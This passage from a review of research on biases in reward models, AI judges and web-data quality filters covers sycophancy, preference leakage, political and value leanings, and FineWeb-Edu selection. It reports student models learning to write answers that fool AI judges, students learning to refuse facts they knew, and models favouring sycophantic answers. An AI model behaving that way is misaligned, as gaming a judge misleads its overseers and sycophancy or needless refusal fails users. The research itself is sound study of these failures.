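On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was over 50%, which is worse than guessing. A strong preference isn't necessarily mistaken, though. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from the majority's on only about 15% of the structure pairs, because people liked lists too.

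The chat models had different weaknesses from the reward models. They chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models favored it slightly less than people did.

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, an imbalance that a developer could easily overlook. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

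The imbalance in the data is a plausible cause, but a reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which may already have had the same leanings. The researchers' proposed fix at least shows that training data can shift these leanings. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs.

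| Feature | Change in disagreement with people after the fix |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | down 17.1 points |
| Length | down 3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | up 3.8 points |
| Structure | up 4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the fix made it worse for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. The feature always appeared in the worse answer of each new pair, so the reward models learned to penalise it even where people liked it. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed, so a developer relying on that test would have noticed neither the original biases nor the improvement.

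### Old and new biases in reward models

Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. Each test used a school mathematics problem with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a long-winded correct answer. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, was much more likely to prefer the correct answer when it was long-winded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing a short wrong answer over the correct one more often when the correct one was long.

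All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training against such a reward model would favour a student that sounds certain whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues also found that sycophancy persisted. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user gave no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Recent models had both the lowest and the second-highest rates.

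Two of the biases were new to research on reward models. One was that every reward model favoured some answer positions over others when a question came with several options. The other was a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how likely each of ten language models was to produce a given answer, compared with the other nine, and checked whether this predicted the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1 in either direction, but for some combinations it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Part of the correlation could reflect quality, since a model that writes good answers will also assign good answers a high probability.

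Their correction works inside the reward model and requires no retraining. The model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before computing a score. They averaged these numbers over answers with a trait, such as wordiness, and over matching answers without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with the trait, and they removed the component along that direction from every answer's numbers before scoring.

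The correction reduced the biases about length and doubt, and reduced the bias about answer order in three of the models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The correction didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing the reward models' preference for answers that agree with mistaken users also reduced their preference for answers that agree with users who were right. Model-specific style also seems too closely tied to an answer's content for such a simple correction to work.

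Neither study trained a student model, so they show that reward models have these biases but not how much of each bias a student would acquire.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that judges can recognize and prefer their own answers, and later work linking this preference to how familiar the text is. If familiarity is enough to cause the preference, a judge may also favour another model that has learned to write like the judge.

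In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other on questions from two standard benchmarks.

To calculate the leakage score for a pair of students, the researchers take each student's win rate under its related judge, subtract its average win rate across the two judges, and divide the result by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student won 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other judge, the score would be 20%.

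For students based on Mistral 7B, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6%, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38% for evenly matched students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4%. The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored almost exactly zero, but those judges may still have been biased. The score measures only differences between two judges, so if GPT-4o and Llama like the same style, each could overrate both students without changing the score.

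Using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the student's training data.

| What the student trained on | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model that had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers from another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Answers from another series in the same family | 2.8% |
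| Other models' answers, compared by the judge (DPO) | 5.2% |

Only the last row concerns preference labels, because in the other rows the student copied text. The 5.2% score suggests that a judge's choices alone can make a student more appealing to that judge, though much less than copying does. The effect was 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other.

The judges did not seem to recognize their own students, since they did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students did write in distinct styles. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the effect.

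Preference leakage can hide the transfer of bias when the same model labels the training data and evaluates the student. Suppose a student trained on GPT-4o's labels learns to write in the style GPT-4o prefers. The closer the student gets to that style, the higher GPT-4o scores it. The student's developer then records an improvement in quality, although another judge might find only a change of style.

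Tsai and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiment, where GPT-4o rated the training answers, judged the final models and served as an opponent. Their Llama student's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% after training on GPT-4o's ratings, and to 40.1% when Llama 3.1 70B rated the training answers instead. GPT-4o may have given better ratings, or it may have preferred the student trained on its own ratings. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance could also have contributed to the difference.

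DeShong and colleagues had five AI judges score small models for coaching dental hygiene students, which they had trained on Claude's answers. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of its training data. But they used only 200 test scenarios, so a small bias could have gone undetected.

### What students take from different judges

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about transfer from judges. The researchers did 814 training runs in which small Qwen and Llama students answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included answer keys, several open models and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers controlled.

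Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set a threshold for accepting it. Lenient thresholds rewarded so many wrong answers that students never learned to admit ignorance. At the strictest threshold, the Qwen judge accepted only answers it rated above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

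Among the 750 training questions, the Llama student correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals that it had previously been able to name and that had not appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the student correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased this knowledge.

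To test whether the 12 verdicts caused this, the researchers replaced a judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts and changed only those 12. The Llama student's refusal rate for former-state capitals was 31% with none of the 12 answers rejected, 85% with four rejected and 97% with all 12 rejected. This is unusually strong evidence of transfer, because everything else about the training stayed the same.

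Judges of similar size also produced different students. Yue and Vance set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key marked correct, and again trained Llama students.

| Judge | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 42% |
| Mistral | 38% |
| OLMo | 7% |
| Gemma | 3% |

The students also amplified their judges' bias against answers about former states. At the strictest threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. Its Llama student refused 89% and 5%, respectively, which widened the gap from 38 to 84 percentage points. Combining judges didn't help because they shared the same bias. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still led students to refuse at least 85% of the former-state capitals they knew.

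The judges' knowledge of individual answers carried over much less. When a judge mistakenly rewarded a wrong answer, the student usually memorized it for that question alone. Knowledgeable judges, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved only about one in a hundred of the students' answers to new questions. Students did pick up a preference about form, however. In all eight runs with a judge that rewarded length, they learned to give long answers to new questions.

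These results make sense because a student model can detect that a new question concerns a former state, or that its answer is long, but has no access to the judge's assessment of whether a new fact is true. The experiment covered only short factual questions and small models. An attempt to find similar blind spots in a refusal task was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

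In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several small judges for open-ended requests to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. After training, the two kinds agreed with the larger model to a fairly similar extent, but the student models trained with their scores turned out very differently. Students of the non-reasoning judges kept scoring higher with their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Students of the reasoning judges scored highly with both, but by learning to write answers that fooled AI judges. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how its student will turn out.

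DPO can magnify a preference about form even more. Geng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. The average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training the model only to imitate the three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged from the original 5.9. DPO on the unequal pairs had taught the model to write more headings, and the pairs set no limit on how many.

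### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A reward can also spread a habit in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The habit appeared mostly when users had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response of the other settings. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

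OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Answers containing them also got into the data for later supervised fine-tuning, so new models could also learn the habit from that data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

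OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the developers added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to discourage mentions of goblins.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a narrow reward can produce a widespread habit, although the company did not report retraining a model without the reward to confirm the cause. The company also didn't say whether a language model, a trained reward model or some other program calculated the reward. The goblin example therefore shows how a judge's taste could spread, although the reward in this case may not have come from a judge.

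### Equal quality with different habits

The finding that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback doesn't rule out these biases. Strong judges can agree with people on more than 80% of ordinary chat comparisons, according to research that DeShong and colleagues cite, but agreement rates and overall win rates don't show whether the remaining disagreements lean in one direction.

A judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs will still train a model to write longer answers if all its errors favour the longer answer. Optimization can amplify even a slight bias by a factor of exp(b/β). Human labellers are biased too, for example by a preference for lists, so a model trained on their labels will also acquire habits, though not necessarily the same ones.

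The claim of equal quality also depends on what researchers compare. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback arose because the student models were first trained on answers from a weaker model than the one that later judged them. In that analysis, training on the stronger model's answers from the start worked better than the feedback pipelines.

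Geng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though with a simple rule in place of human judges. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and labelled each pair twice. GPT-4o chose the better answer for one set of labels, and the rule always selected the larger model's answer for the other. The two sets agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the models trained on them had nearly the same average score over 11 benchmarks, 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the rule's.

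The average hid differences between the students. Their results diverged on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.4 and the other student scored 57.7. Both students had learned from the same answers, so the differences probably came from the one-fifth of pairs on which the labels differed.

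## Value judgments inside reward models and AI judges

Judges and reward models also differ in what they treat as good. When two answers give family advice, one scorer may favour the answer that stresses independence and another the answer that stresses loyalty. Accuracy tests rarely expose this difference because neither choice is factually wrong. Reward models differ partly because of their base models, the existing language models that developers turn into scorers by training them on preference pairs.

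### Love, freedom and the base model

Christian and colleagues tested the extent to which a base model's values survive reward-model training. They started with a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, which gave a complete ranking instead of a sample. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers applied this search to two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

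The newer study covered ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. To measure the difference, the researchers used a dictionary psychologists had compiled of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", while communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Scoring whole vocabularies takes a lot of computation, so the main test ranked 263 words from the dictionary as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

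On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would have ranked them high both times. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group just over 60% of the time.

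The preference is relative, because both groups of models favoured communion among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary. The Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words in that top ten, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. Words about care showed the same reversal, as Gemma-based models ranked them higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. Rankings of words about authority, loyalty and sanctity differed in the same direction on both kinds of question, so those differences may have little to do with values.

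Comparing the ten models can't fully separate the effects of family and size, because three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues also examined the base models directly, comparing the probabilities that the similarly sized Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns. The same split appeared in the chat and pretrained versions of both models, so it existed before anyone built a reward model from them.

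The researchers then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. The formula given earlier for the best possible policy also works in reverse: if training turned one model into another, the reward must have been proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant. This ratio can be extreme for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

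score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. A word with a probability of 60% under Gemma and 20% under Llama scores −0.44. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores almost zero, although the ratio is far larger.

Of more than 85,000 tokens that both models use, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the split, though the gap tended to grow in larger models.

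### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the gap by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When they trained on the roughly 77,000 preference pairs in the Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

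They also trained pairs of reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together, which is more than the popular Skywork collection contains.

Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough to close the gap for other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based one persisted at 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models from another developer, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

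These runs are strong evidence that the base model affects the scorer, because everything else stayed the same. They don't show how much of that effect reaches a student, because the researchers didn't train one. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on students from the top-ranked words, since a student learns to produce whatever scores highest. That is plausible, but students rarely answer in one word. The study also reports ranks, while the amplification formula uses differences in reward between whole answers. The student's own base model has values too, and the KL penalty keeps the student close to them. A direct test would be to train one student with a Llama-based reward model and another with a Gemma-based one, then compare their advice.

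### Political leanings in scorers

Many chat models that could serve as judges lean left when they answer political questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six of them the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 on the left to 2 on the right. Their average scores ranged from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick. Their answers moved right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, so a judge's lean might also shift with what users reveal about themselves in the conversations it compares.

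A model's own answers may reflect different values from its verdicts on other answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested verdicts by having three judges, from the Grok, GPT and Claude families, score a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively, with positive scores meaning left, so the judges placed the balanced answer somewhat left of centre. The test used only one answer of each kind, so the balanced one may really have leaned left.

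Older reward models show a different pattern. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven of them score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The reward models were closest to people from the South with less formal education. The order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67), and prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective did not remove their biases.

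Elle's result may partly come from converting scores to percentages. A reward model whose scores are close together produces nearly equal percentages for every answer, which would resemble the responses of any group whose members disagree. Groups with strong ideologies, whose answers are probably more uniform, were among the worst matches.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of making a model helpful, honest and harmless rest on moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If that is right, a judge that applied those aims faithfully would lean left even without any fault in its training.

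### From political labels to students

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) traced a political lean from preference labels into the models trained on them in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of the same model on the same questions and candidate answers. The preferences for one copy came from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, based on survey data, and the preferences for the other came from an audience with those proportions reversed.

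The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on identical preferences to measure how many. But in all five runs for each model, the Democratic-trained copy gave more Democratic answers on average. If the direction were random, any one model would show this result in all five runs about 3% of the time.

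The Qwen copies also differed in the expected direction on whole subjects left out of training, such as foreign policy. In the other two models, this generalization was weaker and varied by subject. With a gentler training setup, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on less than 4% of questions. The labels came from simulated people rather than an AI judge, but the student learns from labels in the same way regardless of their source.

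Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions where the majority answers of two groups differed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the mix of the two groups' answers in steps of 10 percentage points. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models gave the larger group's answer more often than it appeared in the training data. This amplification occurred under supervised fine-tuning alone and when DPO, GRPO or both followed it, though it was weakest when training ended with GRPO. Having the models reason before answering largely removed the amplification, but they still favoured the larger group.

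Liu and colleagues also found that models that already favoured one party changed little when trained using DPO with equal numbers of examples from each side, but supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set restored an even split. A developer who finds that an earlier judge gave a model a political lean may therefore need to do more than switch to a neutral judge.

### What written principles leave to the judge

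Developers can try to replace a judge's unstated values with written principles, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Claude's new constitution*, this version replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

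Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested how much the constitution determines a judge's verdicts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates certainty. Three open models then ranked candidate answers using the constitution, and scored the same answers on 89 of the criteria. The researchers fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum of an answer's scores predicted its rank.

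The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Gemma 3 12B's rankings gave it a positive fitted weight, meaning they rewarded it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. All three judges had the same principles, so the difference came from how each model applied them. The weights are only estimates, and a positive one could partly reflect some other quality that tends to accompany agreement.

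Because the weights are explicit, a developer can correct them. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy and trained students on the highest-scoring answers. The students' ratings of a piece of writing depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative argument moved students left or right, including on topics absent from training. This suggests a left lean is avoidable in practice, but it doesn't refute the philosophical argument, because the researchers had to add a political aim to the reward.

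In another test, they altered preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. As the bias in the labels increased, students trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, for films as well as jobs. Students trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The criteria recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so the reward could not directly represent the stereotype.

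AI judges often disagree about what a principle means. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and had five open models judge whether real chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. Most ordinary answers contain little that would help a judge decide whether they comply with such a rule.

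This measure makes any two judges seem to disagree more often than they do. If each of five judges independently departed from the common view 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half the cases. He and colleagues also found that the models mostly read rules broadly, though to different degrees. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally made their verdicts more consistent.

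*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges responded correctly when a safety policy became stricter or more lenient, but also changed some verdicts when only the wording changed. The size of this effect varied by model. Two developers who word the same policy differently may therefore get different labels.

When principles conflict, the judge has to decide which matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 21 principles and two collections of human preference labels. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured, and the principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs of answers. The researchers could rank each annotator's priorities by seeing which principle prevailed in these conflicts.

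On Anthropic's collection, labels from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reflected broadly similar priorities, with support for democracy and human rights near the top. The human labels put more weight on rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty. Replacing the human annotators with any of these models would probably shift the labels in a similar direction.

The same study suggests that students do not necessarily absorb a scorer's priorities. A Llama-based reward model trained on the human labels ranked only 14% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labellers. A Llama chat model trained with such rewards reversed 71% of the pairs when it judged answers itself, compared with 69% before training. Training barely changed the chat model's priorities as a judge, although it may have changed the model's own answers more.

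People also choose the principles, and their choices may change with the wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that people might support "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" to different degrees, although the two mean the same thing. It proposes testing such pairs but doesn't report a result for this one.

### Human raters are biased too

Human raters also bring their own values. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

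These differences carried over to the models trained on the ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. Human labels are therefore not a neutral standard for measuring a judge's bias.

People can also follow stated principles less closely than AI models do. Buyl and colleagues found that the human labels in Anthropic's collection went against the principles in 29% of the cases where no principles conflicted, compared with 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels. However, the human annotators had never seen these principles, and the study used GPT-4o's interpretation of them to judge the labels.

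Working conditions could add another shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who switch between reviewing distressing material and ranking chat answers might begin to favour unusually intense emotional validation. They offer this as a hypothesis and haven't measured the effect.

Human and AI labelling differ mainly in how biases combine. A single AI judge has one fixed bias, while human annotators have both a shared bias and personal ones, and only the personal ones average out.

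In the earlier example, a judge's bias of 0.2 multiplied the odds of the favoured feature by 7.4 when β was 0.1. Suppose instead that 1,000 people label equal shares of the data, each with a bias of 0.2 in a random direction. Their average bias would typically be about 0.006, which would change the odds by a factor of about 1.07. If they all also shared a bias of 0.1, the factor would be about 2.7, and hiring more people who share it wouldn't reduce it.

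Törnberg and colleagues saw the benefit of mixing when they gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population. They ran this experiment once, with a very small Qwen model.

| Feedback from the general population | Questions on which the two copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Human ratings also record disagreement. In the study by Ali and colleagues, raters scored the same answer differently in about 85% of cases. People within each group disagreed too, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can use these ratings to see where values differ and decide how to weigh them. Keeping all the ratings reduced the students' toxicity by about 53% more than keeping only the majority's verdict. A single AI judge with a fixed prompt may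 give nearly the same verdict every time, which makes a contested judgment look settled.

Asking one model to answer as many different people doesn't reliably restore the missing variety. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes AI judges that rated text for offensiveness, intimacy and politeness while adopting the profile of a particular group, such as Black women. The profiles changed the ratings, but in one analysis only 5 of 11 moved them in the same direction that the group's own ratings differed from the human average.

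## Quality scores and metadata that decide what a model reads

Developers collect far more web text than they train a language model on, and they increasingly use labelling models to choose what to keep. These quality filters determine which subjects and kinds of writing the student model learns from, before a judge's verdicts influence how it answers.

### How FineWeb-Edu selected its pages

Developers commonly filter web pages with a small classifier that imitates a large model's scores, because running the large model on every page would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that limits a model's training text to elementary-school material, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million.

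FineWeb-Edu became the template for many later datasets. To build it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text that they had already cleaned with simple rules. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in teaching schoolchildren.

Their prompt has Llama score each page by adding up to five points. A page earns the first point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the second if it covers such a topic superficially or in a disorganized way. It earns the third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from school curricula. The fourth is for something like a good textbook chapter, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material. The developers aimed the prompt at younger pupils so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical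 pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

The classifier learned to reproduce Llama's scores. On pages it hadn't been trained on, it scored 82% on F1, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages. But Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's scores as the correct answers, so the figure measures agreement with Llama. If Llama consistently overrated some kind of page, a classifier that did the same would be counted as correct.

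The filter kept only pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens and discarded about 91% of the text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical web text, reports that 8% of general web pages score at least 3 and 36% score at least 2, so lowering the threshold by one point would have kept more than four times as many pages.

Penedo and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from each dataset. FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both tests resemble exams, so training on text that resembles school lessons gives models an advantage on them. The developers chose a cutoff of 3 as the best compromise between these tests and others, such as HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

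### From one score to many tags

Later developers have reused the short FineWeb-Edu prompt, which was written for English pages, to help select text in other languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 German pages with this prompt and with new prompts for coherence and information value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also used the original prompt, adding only information about the language.

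Scores can also determine how often the student model trains on a page. NVIDIA used classifiers to divide Nemotron-CC, its large web dataset, into quality tiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained outside NVIDIA using these tiers. Its developers used the top tier three times and the next tier once, and left out the medium tier, which contains about 2 trillion tokens.

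Different filters can select quite different parts of the web. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the one used for another dataset, DCLM, which was meant to favor informative text. Only 368 websites appeared in both classifiers' top 1,000. NVIDIA's developers therefore combined classifiers so that each could pick up good pages the others missed.

Some datasets now keep most pages and tag them, so that whoever trains the model can choose which to use. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a small model labelled 24 trillion tokens of web text in 12 categories, including topic, format and complexity. Idahl and colleagues use 18 properties, including safety and geographic relevance, because they think a single score mixes up different kinds of quality. *CORTEX* (2026) has several leading models score each sample, but combines reasoning, accuracy, expression and harmful content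 in one assessment. A developer can't tell from such a score alone whether a page was marked down for bad writing or for describing violence.

Topic tags can also correct a filter's bias towards certain subjects. *Olmo 3* sorted web pages into 24 topics and then into 20 quality levels within each topic. This method can keep the best entertainment pages even if the classifier scores entertainment low in general. It doesn't correct a bias that exists within every topic, such as one against a dialect.

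*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a similar system, in which subject, difficulty and educational value set each document's weight. Its developers benefited most from giving more weight to highly educational text at high-school and undergraduate level. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) uses tags from Qwen 2.5 32B to find useful pages in the low-quality tiers that other developers discard. For quick experiments it uses a much smaller classifier, which is given only the first 512 tokens of a page and was noticeably worse at identifying document types.

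### Finding a lean in what is missing

FineWeb-Edu contains mostly reasonable educational pages. It leaves out the pages its classifier rejected, so a reader can't tell from the dataset what was removed, and the student isn't trained on those pages. To find a bias in the selection, an auditor needs either the original collection for comparison or the classifier to run on chosen texts. Penedo and colleagues published both, which helps explain why so much of the evidence concerns their dataset.

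Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the classifier by having a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from below the threshold to above it. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. Some of this increase is expected, since the scoring prompt rewards coherent and well-organized writing. But two pages with the same facts can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of their style.

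The bias seems to begin with the labelling model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people score 100 pages using the same prompt as Llama 3.1 70B, and the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The test used pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

A classifier can add its own faults. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that learned to associate quality with document length because its examples of good and bad text differed in length. The association disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths. They also found that such filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that the pages they keep don't necessarily resemble the good examples.

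### Whose writing the filters remove

An influential early audit, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter had learned from texts people chose, before developers commonly used language models to write the scores. It gave high scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

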